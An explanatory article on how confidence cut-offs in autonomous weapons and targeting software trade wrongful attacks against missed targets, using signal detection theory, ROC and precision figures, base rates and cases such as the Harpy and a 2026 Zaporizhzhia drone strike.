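# Setting decision thresholds for autonomous force: how a confidence cut-off trades false positives against false negatives

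## Where the cut-off sits between a sensor reading and an attack

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The United States Department of Defense uses nearly these words in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. The weapon's software compares sensor readings with a stored description of the things it should attack, called the target profile, and the weapon attacks when the match is strong enough.

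Somebody has to set the cut-off, or decision threshold, which is how confident the system must be that something is a target before the weapon attacks it. No sensor or software separates targets from everything else without error, so lowering the cut-off leads to more attacks on people and objects that are not targets, while raising it lets more real targets go. Either error can kill people, such as the passengers on a wrongly attacked bus or the crew of a ship whose defence gun does not fire at an incoming missile.

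### One engagement, step by step

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a study in international law, describes the core of target selection as scanning an area and matching what turns up against criteria that people have set. An example is a weapon with a camera, sent over farmland to find self-propelled guns (artillery pieces on their own tracks). The numbers in this example are invented.

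1. The camera records an image. Other weapons measure heat, movement, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions.
2. The software picks an object out of the background, here a long vehicle at the edge of a wood. A gun under a good camouflage net may never get this far. It then receives no score and escapes whatever the cut-off.
3. The software compares the vehicle with the target profile. A profile can hold a shape, a heat or radar signature, a typical speed, or features that the software has learned from many images.
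4. The comparison produces a confidence score, say 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score expresses how strongly the object matches the profile. It is not automatically a probability, so 0.84 need not mean that 84 in 100 such objects are guns.
5. The software checks the score against the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.80, the vehicle counts as a target. If it is 0.90, the vehicle does not.
6. The weapon attacks, or it goes on searching.

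The vehicle is the same whether the cut-off is 0.80 or 0.90. Only the number differs, and the number settles whether the weapon dives.

In an autonomous weapon, no person looks at the object between the fifth and sixth steps. Sari writes that the system treats a positive match as both validation of the target and approval to engage it. In a planned NATO operation, these are separate jobs: headquarters staff assess whether a proposed target is lawful, and a commander approves it. Just before the attack, the crew must positively identify the target, which means confirming that the object in view is the one headquarters validated. A weapon that finds its own targets does the equivalent of this last check by comparing a score with a cut-off.

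### The four possible outcomes

An object either is a target or is not, and its score either reaches the cut-off or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Score at or above the cut-off | Score below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| **The object is a target** | True positive: the weapon attacks a target | False negative: the weapon lets a target go |
| **The object is not a target** | False positive: the weapon attacks something that is not a target | True negative: the weapon leaves the object alone |

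A false positive is a non-target that the system treats as a target. If a person or a machine uses force against it, that is a wrongful engagement. A false negative is a real target that the system does not treat as one. The gun under the camouflage net is also a false negative, although no cut-off could have caught it.

Changing the cut-off moves objects between the columns of the table, but not between the rows. An object's row depends on what it is and on what people mean by a target when they write the profile. If the profile fits civilian objects, the weapon will still hit something it should not, even when the software matches the profile perfectly.

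### Weapons and decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or assessments to people and applies no force itself. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, runs computer vision over drone video and satellite images and marks objects for human analysts. Habsora, an Israeli system, reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data and alerts an analyst when they agree, for example when a suspect telephone number turns up at a particular address. Lavender, which Israel's army reportedly used to rate people in Gaza, is also a decision-support system. Sari sets such software apart because at least one human decision comes between its output and any physical effect.

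In a decision-support system, the cut-off determines which candidates the analyst sees. A low cut-off fills the list with doubtful candidates, while a high one leaves out real targets, which analysts are unlikely to notice if the software never shows them. A false positive wastes some of the analyst's time if the analyst catches it. If the analyst misses it and a strike follows, it becomes a wrongful engagement, just as it would with an autonomous weapon. Sari also observes that automation sometimes reduces the operator's role to confirmation, and in that case rather little human judgment is applied between the cut-off and the attack.

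Some armed drones work in a similar way. The Kolibri 10 is a small drone that a pilot flies through its camera. According to the manufacturer's account in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, its software draws a rectangle around possible targets, and the drone homes in on one only after the pilot confirms the attack. Because the pilot selects the target, the drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system, but its software still needs some rule for which objects get a rectangle.

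### Two configurations: the Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari models two configurations on real Israeli weapons. They show that the decision to attack can depend on the same cut-off to very different degrees.

The Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself in the attack. It is designed to attack air-defence radars. Before launch, its users program it to fly to a set area, and they don't need to know where any radar is or whether there is one. Once there, it searches for radar emissions and compares the signature of each with a stored library of known hostile systems. When it finds a match, it dives onto the source. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the Harpy aborts the attack.

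People settle three things in advance, and the machine handles everything after that: that hostile air-defence radars are a class of lawful targets, which signatures go into the library, and how certain a match must be. Sari places the Harpy at the cautious end of the range because the feature it matches, the hostile emission, also defines the target category. A false positive would require a signal from another source that resembles a library entry closely enough to count as a match. The weapon also strikes as soon as it confirms a match, so it does not have to track a chosen object over time.

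Rafael's SPICE-250 is a guided munition with a camera and automatic target recognition. Its software learns the characteristics of a type of target before the strike, then compares the camera's images with them. In standard use, the operator chooses the type of target and assigns each munition its own target before release. Rafael leaves users to decide, in their policy and rules of engagement, whether a munition that fails to find its target may attack something else. Rafael has described automatic selection of a second target as a possible later addition.

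Sari's configuration goes further than this standard use. He assumes users send such a munition to search an area for two classes of target, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, whose positions are unknown at launch. The munition detects candidates, classifies each one, ranks those that qualify, tracks the one it selects and confirms the match before it strikes. People have again set the classes, profiles, level of certainty and ranking rules beforehand.

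The score measures how closely the shapes and textures in a camera image resemble features the software has learned to associate with enemy guns, not whether the vehicle is one. Sari calls these proxy features, and the reliability of a match depends on how well they correspond to the facts that make an object a lawful target. A tracked excavator with its arm stretched out, for example, might share enough of them to score as a gun. The same cut-off, such as 0.90, can therefore represent much weaker evidence in one weapon than in another.

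Sari argues that if "learning" means that the system alters its own profiles or required level of certainty, it becomes harder to tell whether the system is applying a decision that people made or making a new one.

### Where such weapons are in use

Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. It searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks and fires without operator input during the engagement. The ICRC also counts active protection systems, some loitering munitions and mines as autonomous weapons or as weapons with autonomous modes. Sari disagrees about mines, which react to whatever presses or approaches them and, in his view, apply no discriminating criteria.

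So far, users have typically directed these weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, according to the ICRC. Almost all the weapons have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The ICRC also warns of a trend towards loosening these limits. An early but disputed sign of this trend is a United Nations panel's report that Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions with a "fire, forget and find" capability were used in Libya in March 2020.

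In Ukraine, an operator commonly finds and designates a target, and software steers the drone through the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both sides now use this "last-mile" guidance routinely. The Ukrainian defence ministry claimed in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and it maintains that a human decides whether to use the technology. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Locking on to an object the operator has already chosen does not make a drone an autonomous weapon.

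Reports of drones that choose their own targets are fewer and weaker. On 10 June 2026 a claim surfaced that Ukrainian forces had used drones in a "Terminator mode" to kill Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and treats the claim as unconfirmed. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes the account to a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who described ten drones cut off from their communications link. Ukrainian tests in Russian-occupied Crimea are more firmly acknowledged. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times about them and said they had killed no civilians. Digital Trends gives the targets as fuel stores and military equipment.

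### The strike in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The most detailed case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. That evening the regional administration reported that a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station, killing two people and wounding nine (RegioNews, *Россияне ударили по Запорожью*, 2026). The death toll later rose to three. The administration's report did not mention artificial intelligence.

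The claim that the drone chose its own target comes from a New York Times investigation of 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out its evidence. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the newspaper that operators had sent about six drones towards a petrol station. They believe that on the final approach one drone's software picked out a target itself, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there.

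Sources outside Ukraine support some of this. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But Meduza points out that the investigation did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

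The drones also had no antennas for contact with an operator, which rules out the usual kind of remote control. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could fly a pre-programmed route. The case for autonomous selection therefore rests mainly on the unencrypted data in the module, where Ukrainian specialists say they found terrain images and code showing which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. This is good evidence that Russia is experimenting with self-targeting drones, but the claim that the fatal drone selected its own target still comes from one party to the war. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, though in Rzeczpospolita's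 version she added the condition that the findings are right.

If the findings are right, the three deaths are hard to place in the table of outcomes. The software may have correctly recognised propane tanks, which somebody had trained it to look for at a place full of civilians, and the drone then flew into a wall. A stricter cut-off would have prevented the attack only if the match had been weak. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports how strong a match the software required.

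## How moving the cut-off exchanges one error for the other

Some error is unavoidable whenever targets and non-targets can receive the same scores. A self-propelled gun half hidden by branches may score lower than a tracked excavator in full view. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, gives the rate of each error at a particular cut-off.

### Two overlapping distributions

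Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of someone looking down a street on a foggy night. The sound of footsteps, a trace of perfume and a faint outline combine as evidence that a person is approaching. The strength of that evidence varies because the fog and the responses of the observer's nerves vary. On average the evidence is stronger when a person is there, but occasionally an empty street produces more of it than an occupied one.

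The confidence score for one type of gun varies with its distance, its angle to the camera, the light and the mud on its hull. If engineers plotted the scores of many such guns, they would get a hump, with most scores near the middle and fewer towards the edges. The scores of non-targets would form another hump lower down the scale. Where the humps overlap, a score could have come from a gun or a non-target.

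The cut-off is a vertical line through this overlap, with the false positives to its right and the false negatives to its left. Moving the line shrinks one group and enlarges the other.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies this model to an autonomous weapon whose designers program the threshold into its software. The paper assumes that the weapon detects every object in its area and only has to classify them. A real weapon also overlooks some objects, like the gun under the camouflage net, so its total misses will be higher than the model predicts.

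### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a classifier's scores follow a bell-shaped normal curve for each group, with a mean of 0 for non-targets and 3 for targets. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the scores in each group lie within 1 of that group's mean.

These scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, whereas the vehicle at the edge of the wood scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale does not affect the errors, because only the order of the scores determines which objects reach a given cut-off.

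The distance between the two means, counted in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). It measures how well the classifier tells the groups apart, and here it is 3. If Q(x) stands for the share of a standard normal curve that lies above x, and c for the cut-off, then:

- false positive rate = Q(c)
- detection rate = Q(c − 3)

A cut-off of 2 is two standard deviations above the non-targets' mean, so 2.3% of non-targets, or Q(2), score above it. It is one standard deviation below the targets' mean, so 84% of targets, or Q(−1), score above it and the weapon misses the other 16%. *Underwater Barrier Sensing Under a Network False-Alarm Budget* (2026) uses nearly the same formulas for sonar, with background noise in place of non-targets.

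| Cut-off | False positive rate | Detection rate | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 84% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 50% |

As the cut-off rises, more targets are missed for each additional non-target spared. Among 1,000 targets and 1,000 non-targets, raising the cut-off from 1.5 to 2 spares 44 more non-targets and misses 92 more targets, or about two targets for each non-target spared. The ratio is about nine to one between 2 and 2.5, and about 39 to one between 2.5 and 3. By then few non-targets are left above the cut-off, and it is moving through the range where the targets' scores are most concentrated.

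Whether sparing one non-target justifies letting 39 targets escape depends on how much harm each error does, which the curves cannot show. The counts are also based on equal numbers of targets and non-targets. If targets are rare, a much larger share of attacks will be on non-targets at the same error rates.

### The ROC curve

Engineers usually plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve.

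In the example, the curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is so high that the weapon attacks nothing. At a cut-off of 3, the weapon attacks 50% of targets and only 0.13% of non-targets. As the cut-off falls further, these shares rise to 69% and 0.6%, then 84% and 2.3%, then 93% and 6.7%. The curve then flattens towards the top right corner, where the weapon attacks everything it examines. A classifier that could not tell targets from non-targets at all would follow the straight diagonal between the two corners.

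Changing the cut-off moves the weapon to another point on the same curve, while improving the classifier changes the curve. Suppose a sharper camera raises the mean score of targets from 3 to 4 and changes nothing else. At a cut-off of 2, the false positive rate is still 2.3%, but the weapon now misses only 2.3% of targets instead of 16%. If its users instead raised the cut-off to 3, the weapon would miss 16% of targets, as before, but the false positive rate would drop from 2.3% to 0.13%.

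If a manufacturer says an update halved the false positives, the classifier may have improved, or someone may just have raised the cut-off. Comparing the detection rate before and after the update would show which happened.

Researchers often reduce the ROC curve to a single number, the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for the diagonal. That number is a poor guide for weapons. *Quantifying System-Level Performance Bottlenecks in Hyperspectral Target Detection* (2026) points out that the area is insensitive to performance at false positive rates below 0.001, which are often the critical ones when targets are rare. That part of the graph is a strip 0.001 wide, so it can add at most 0.001 to the area. Two ROC curves can also cross, in which case one classifier is better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones.

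### Origins in statistics and radar

Neyman and Pearson (1933) worked out the underlying logic for statistical tests in general, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They looked for rules of behaviour that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run, rather than a way to know whether each separate hypothesis was true. One such rule is to reject a hypothesis whenever some measured quantity exceeds a fixed value. If the hypothesis is "this object is not a target", rejecting it when it is true is a false positive, and accepting it when it is false is a false negative.

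The two statisticians compared the choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges should have to vote for a conviction. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on things like the punishment and the danger that released criminals pose. One could work out mathematically how to control the two risks, they said, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

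Neyman and Pearson fix a tolerable rate for one error and then find the test that minimises the other. The best test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. In the worked example this ratio rises steadily with the score, so a simple cut-off on the score is already the best rule available. Such a rule only limits errors over many cases. As Neyman and Pearson acknowledged, it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case, which for a weapon means a particular vehicle or person.

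Radar engineers needed this logic because a receiver picks up noise as well as echoes. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer should decide whether a varying voltage came from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the theory developed in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where psychologists soon applied it to human hearing and sight. The Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets* traces the idea back to radar experts in the Second World War. The word "receiver" in "receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve" comes from this work.

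### How engineers measure target recognition

*Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, defines the probability of detection as the number of targets correctly detected divided by the number of targets in the test data. This number is nearly useless by itself, since software that marked every pixel as a target would score 100%. Testers may also leave out misses when the targets are out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. A weapon with an advertised detection rate of 95% could therefore miss most hidden guns.

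False positives are harder to express as a rate because nobody can say how many non-targets a landscape contains. Each bush, rock and shadow might count as one. Some testers divide the image into target-sized tiles and count the tiles, an approach the chapter calls imprecise. Others count false alarms per square kilometre, per hour, per image or per square degree of the sensor's view.

These measures depend on both the classifier and the number of objects it processes. At a cut-off of 2, the classifier in the worked example raises 23 false alarms an hour if it processes 1,000 non-targets in that time, and 230 if it processes 10,000.

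Testers have to settle several other questions before they can count anything:

- In video, the same rock can set off 30 false alarms a second. Testers may count these as one error or as 30.
- The civilian version of a military truck may look identical to the software. Testers have to decide whether detecting it is a success or a false alarm.
- Some rates are too low to check. To verify 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, testers would have to establish what was on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

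Measuring false alarms by image area can also undercount small false detections and penalise large ones too heavily, according to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026). Counting the false detections in each frame avoids this problem.

Radar engineers often choose a false alarm rate first and derive the cut-off from it. A constant-false-alarm-rate detector estimates the surrounding noise and adjusts the cut-off to keep the intended false alarm rate constant. *CT-CFAR* (2025) distinguishes this preset rate from the measured false alarm rate, and the two can differ.

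#### Metrics for image detectors

A modern image detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a class label and a confidence score. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers grade these detections. They compare the detector's box with one drawn by a person, and divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If this ratio, called "intersection over union", reaches a chosen value, often 0.5, the detection counts as correct.

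At each confidence cut-off, researchers then calculate recall, which is another name for the detection rate, and precision, which is the share of detections that are correct. They plot one against the other, and the area under the curve is the average precision. For one set of images, Karlson and colleagues report that the same detector had an average precision of 90.74% when boxes had to overlap by 0.5 to count as a correct detection, and 76.21% when they had to overlap by 0.75.

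According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, researchers have moved from detection and false alarm probabilities towards accuracy and average precision. This shift makes it easier to rank detectors, but it also makes it harder to choose the single cut-off that a weapon uses in the field, because average precision combines the results for many cut-offs.

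Readers can also confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate, which *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by all non-targets, while the false discovery rate is the number of false positives divided by all detections. If software examines 1,000 non-targets and 10 targets, detects all 10 targets and produces 20 false positives, its false positive rate is 2% (20/1,000) and its false discovery rate is 67% (20/30).

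### A published curve

*EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives enough points to trace two real curves. The task is to detect small drones by the sound of their rotors. Of the 19,275 one-second clips in the data, 2,420 contain a drone and the rest contain everyday noises and speech. One classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The other is a neural network that learns its own features from the sound.

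| False positive rate | Drones detected by the random forest | Drones detected by the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.3% | 93.8% |
| 5% | 87.5% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 92.4% | 97.5% |

Each column shows the effect of changing the cut-off, and each row shows the effect of using a better classifier. The network detects more drones at a 1% false positive rate than the random forest does at 10%. Its advantage is largest at the strictest setting. At 10%, the two classifiers' margins of error overlap.

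The random forest comes close to the classifier in the worked example, which would detect 75%, 91% and 96% of targets at these three false positive rates. The network's results fit a pair of equal normal curves less well, because they correspond to a d′ of about 3.9 at a false positive rate of 1% but about 3.2 at 10%. Real scores rarely follow normal curves exactly, so engineers have to measure the trade-off curve.

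A microphone that listens continuously produces 3,600 one-second clips an hour, so even a 1% false-positive rate would mean 36 false alarms an hour if the surroundings sounded like the test data. People might tolerate that many from an alarm, but hardly from a weapon that fired each time.

Shulman used the Neyman-Pearson approach, choosing the three false positive rates first and then reading off the detection rates. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) does the same with false alarm limits of 1% and 5%.

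Engineers can also choose an acceptable miss rate first and accept the false positives that result. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes software that finds drones in the radio data of mobile-phone base stations. To keep as many drones as possible, its designers set each cut-off at the 5th percentile of the drones' scores, the value that 95% of drones exceed. The average number of false objects per frame fell from 61.34 to 2.58. That may suit a tracker whose results are checked further, but a weapon with this setting would still have two or three false targets per frame on average.

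### Requiring several looks

If there is time for a second look, a weapon can produce fewer false positives for the same rate of missed targets. Suppose it attacks only if an object scores at least 2 on two separate looks, and the errors on the two looks are independent. The chance that a non-target passes both looks is 2.3% of 2.3%, or about 0.05%. A target passes both looks 71% of the time, so the weapon misses 29% of targets. With a single look, missing 29% would require a cut-off of about 2.45, and the false positive rate would be 0.7%, about fourteen times as high.

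Other rules are possible, and they give very different results with the same cut-off of 2:

| Rule for attacking | False positive rate | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| One look, and the object passes | 2.3% | 16% |
| Two looks, and the object passes both | 0.05% | 29% |
| Three looks, and the object passes at least two | 0.15% | 6.8% |
| Ten looks, and the object passes at least one | 21% | almost none |

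Requiring a match in two looks out of three produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than relying on a single look. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025), which deals with detecting ships by satellite radar, shows that requiring only one match in ten looks raises the detection rate from 36.9% per look to 99% overall, but it raises the false-alarm rate in the same way. A loitering munition that repeatedly scans the same field and dives at the first match is following this rule, even if nobody chose it. The longer it circles, the more likely it is to attack any particular non-target below.

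These gains depend on the errors being independent, which they seldom are when one camera looks repeatedly. A tracked excavator that resembles a gun in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, and if every error repeated in this way, a second look would correct none of them. Suppose instead that half the false positives at a cut-off of 2 come from such objects, which pass every time. The second look cannot remove them, so the false positive rate stays above 1.1%, more than twenty times the 0.05% calculated for independent errors.

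Shulman describes the same dependence in sound, where clips from one recording session share a background, a recording channel and an individual drone. A different kind of sensor is more likely to make independent errors. Douer and Meyer's model assumes uncorrelated observations, which they suggest may hold when one is optical and the other electromagnetic. A heat sensor might distinguish a gun that has just fired from an excavator that has stood idle all day, even if the two look alike on camera.

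### A band of scores in which the weapon holds fire

A single cut-off forces a decision about every object, including those whose scores fall where the score distributions for targets and non-targets overlap. Designers can use two cut-offs instead. The weapon attacks objects above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one as non-targets, and holds fire on anything in between, which it leaves undecided. Neyman and Pearson allowed for this third outcome, writing that one may also "remain in doubt".

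In the worked example, if the lower cut-off is 1.5 and the upper one is 2.5, the weapon attacks 69% of targets and 0.6% of non-targets. Another 24% of targets and 6% of non-targets fall between the cut-offs.

If the weapon holds fire on these objects and flies on, it makes the same errors as it would with a single cut-off at 2.5, missing 31% of targets. The band helps only if the system gets new information to settle the doubtful cases, by taking another look, using another sensor or referring them to a person.

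Suppose the weapon takes a second, independent look at the objects in the band and attacks those that now score at least 2. It then misses 10.5% of targets overall, with a false positive rate of about 0.8%. Both rates are lower than with a single look at a cut-off of 2, and the weapon looks twice at only 6% of non-targets.

Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, measured the practical drawbacks of such a band. Their system listens for the radio link between a drone and its controller. It should raise an alarm when a controller is linked to an aircraft, but not when the controller is on and the aircraft is off. The team recorded three commercial drones indoors from about two metres away, with 60 scans of linked aircraft, 60 of controllers alone and 20 of ordinary background signals.

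With a single threshold, the system confirmed 90% of the linked aircraft but raised a false alarm for 35% of the lone controllers. The team then used two thresholds, setting the upper one to limit such false alarms to 5% in the training data. In the test scans, the false alarm rate fell to 5%, but the system confirmed only 40% of the linked aircraft and deferred 42% of all scans.

Nearly all the difficulty came from one model, the DJI Phantom. For the other two drones together, a single threshold confirmed 97.5% of linked aircraft with 2.5% false alarms, and the band made no difference. The Phantom's signals looked much the same with and without an aircraft, and a single threshold gave detection and false alarm rates of 70%, a point on the diagonal of the ROC graph. With the band, the system confirmed a quarter of the linked Phantoms and deferred half of the Phantom scans. Upadhyay and colleagues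 conclude that anyone who reports the lower false alarm rate should also report the lost detections and deferred cases.

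## How rare targets turn a small error rate into many wrongful attacks

A commander usually cares more about precision, the share of the system's matches that are real targets, than about the false positive rate. Precision depends on the classifier, the cut-off and the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the objects the system examines. In most places cars, tractors and lorries far outnumber guns, so the base rate is low.

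### Counting the matches

Suppose the classifier in the worked example, whose scores average 0 for non-targets and 3 for targets, examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are guns. At a cut-off of 2, it matches 84% of the guns, or about 8, and 2.3% of the 990 non-targets, or about 22. About 73% of the attacks would be wrongful, even though the classifier correctly rejects almost 98% of non-targets.

At a cut-off of 3, the system matches 5 guns and 1.3 non-targets on average, so precision rises to 79%. But if the same 10 guns are among 10,000 objects, the same cut-off matches 5 guns and 13 non-targets, and precision falls back to 27%.

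| Cut-off | Precision if half the objects are targets | Precision with 10 targets in 1,000 | Precision with 10 targets in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 97% | 27% | 3.6% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 53% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 79% | 27% |

To get back to 79% with 10 targets in 10,000, the users would have to raise the cut-off to about 3.9. The weapon would then miss more than 80% of the guns.

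### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes a probability, gives the same results as a formula. If b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, then targets that reach the cut-off make up b × D of all objects, and non-targets that reach it make up (1 − b) × F. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

precision = (b × D) / (b × D + (1 − b) × F)

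With 10 targets in 1,000 and a cut-off of 2, this is 0.0084 / (0.0084 + 0.0226), or 27%.

The 27% figure appears twice because the stricter cut-off raises D/F tenfold, which offsets targets being ten times as rare. When an object reaches the cut-off, the odds that it is a target are multiplied by D/F. If 10 objects in 1,000 are targets, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a cut-off of 2, where D/F is 37, raises them to 37 to 99. If 10 in 10,000 are targets, the odds start at 1 to 999, and a cut-off of 3, where D/F is 370, raises them to 370 to 999. Both results are equivalent to a probability of about 27%.

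Precision is an average over every object at or above the cut-off, so an object that just reaches the cut-off is less likely to be a target than the average object that meets it. With 10 target guns among 1,000 objects and a cut-off of 2, an object that scores exactly 2 has only about a 4% chance of being a gun.

The difference between a false positive rate and a false discovery rate also matters for Lavender. Its reported 10% error would mean far more people wrongly marked if it were a share of everyone the system rated than if it were a share of the people it marked.

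### Why an ROC curve hides the problem

Neither rate on the ROC curve depends on the number of non-targets, so the curve is the same for 10 guns among 1,000 objects as for 10 guns among 10,000.

*LIUBoost* (2017), a paper on classifying data in which one group is rare, points out that a large change in the number of false positives can barely move the false positive rate. The same change has a much greater effect on precision, which compares false positives with true positives instead of with the many true negatives. With 10 guns among 10,000 objects, lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2.5 raises the number of false positives from 13 to 62. The false positive rate rises by only about half a percentage point, but precision drops from 27% to 10%.

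A precision-recall curve shows this drop by plotting precision against recall (the detection rate). With 10 guns among 1,000 objects, precision is 79% at 50% recall and 27% at 84% recall. With 10 guns among 10,000 objects, precision at those recall levels is 27% and 3.6%. A classifier that guessed at random would give a flat line at the base rate.

*Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of such measures, cites a proof by Davis and Goadrich that the ROC and precision-recall curves for the same data correspond one to one. The precision-recall curve also reflects the base rate of the test data, which can mislead a buyer. If half the test images show guns, precision at a cut-off of 2 is 97%, but the same classifier at the same cut-off has a precision of 27% where one object in 100 is a gun. A safer method is to use Bayes' rule to combine the detection rate and false positive rate from the test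 with an estimate of the local base rate.

*Resolving power* warns that a measured precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate even for the test conditions, especially when the sample is small and targets are rare. In a test with 10 guns, detecting one more gun raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points.

Machine-learning researchers often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for comparing classifiers when targets are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes that it is generally better than the area under the ROC curve, and shows that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. A developer using it to choose a weapon's classifier could therefore pick the one that improved most in areas full of guns over one that improved where nearly everything is civilian.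 The objection is to ranking classifiers by the area, but precision at a particular cut-off and base rate still gives the expected share of attacks that hit targets.

### Trumbull's armoured vehicles and school buses

In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), law professor Charles Trumbull describes a hypothetical weapon that circles over an area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives onto it and explodes. In tests, the weapon recognises armoured vehicles 99% of the time, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

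How often the weapon would attack a bus depends on how many buses are in the area. Suppose the area contains 10 armoured vehicles, and the weapon misidentifies only buses.

| School buses in the area | Armoured vehicles matched | Buses matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |

Each weapon can attack only once. If it comes across the vehicles in random order, the precision is roughly the chance that its one attack hits an armoured vehicle.

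Trumbull considers the risk of hitting a bus full of children unacceptable for the modest advantage of destroying one armoured vehicle. His remedies leave the classifier as it is and change how the operators use the weapon:

- They can send it at night. It could still attack a bus, but there would probably be no children on board. This reduces the harm of a false positive.
- They can locate the schools in the area and program the weapon not to fly within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of them. Buses usually stand in school car parks at night, so the weapon would examine fewer buses. This raises the base rate.
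- They can choose a smaller munition in towns, where civilians may be near a correctly identified armoured vehicle. This reduces the harm of a correct attack and has no effect on precision.

If the area has 100 buses and 95 are inside the exclusion zones at night, the weapon examines only 5. It then wrongly matches an average of 0.5 buses instead of 10, and precision rises from 50% to 95%. The zones would prevent far fewer false matches during the day, when the buses are on the roads.

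An exclusion zone also protects any armoured vehicle that parks next to a school. If 2 of the 10 park there, the weapon matches at most 7.9 of the 10. The night-time remedy assumes that the buses run only during normal school hours, which would be a poor assumption if they were evacuating people after dark.

Operators can draw these zones only if they know from testing that the weapon confuses buses with armoured vehicles. An overall false positive rate may hide this. Suppose the weapon is tested on 100 buses and 9,900 cars, and mistakes 10% of the buses and 0.01% of the cars for armoured vehicles. The overall rate is 0.11%, and operators who saw only this number would have no reason to worry about schools. Trumbull adds that his remedies are feasible only if developers build the controls into the weapon and operators are trained to use them.

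### Limits on area, time and number

The ICRC has proposed legal limits on how long, over what area and on what scale autonomous weapons may operate. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, similarly thinks militaries could probably already use these weapons lawfully against military vehicles, or in places without civilians such as under the sea, if they restricted them enough in time and space.

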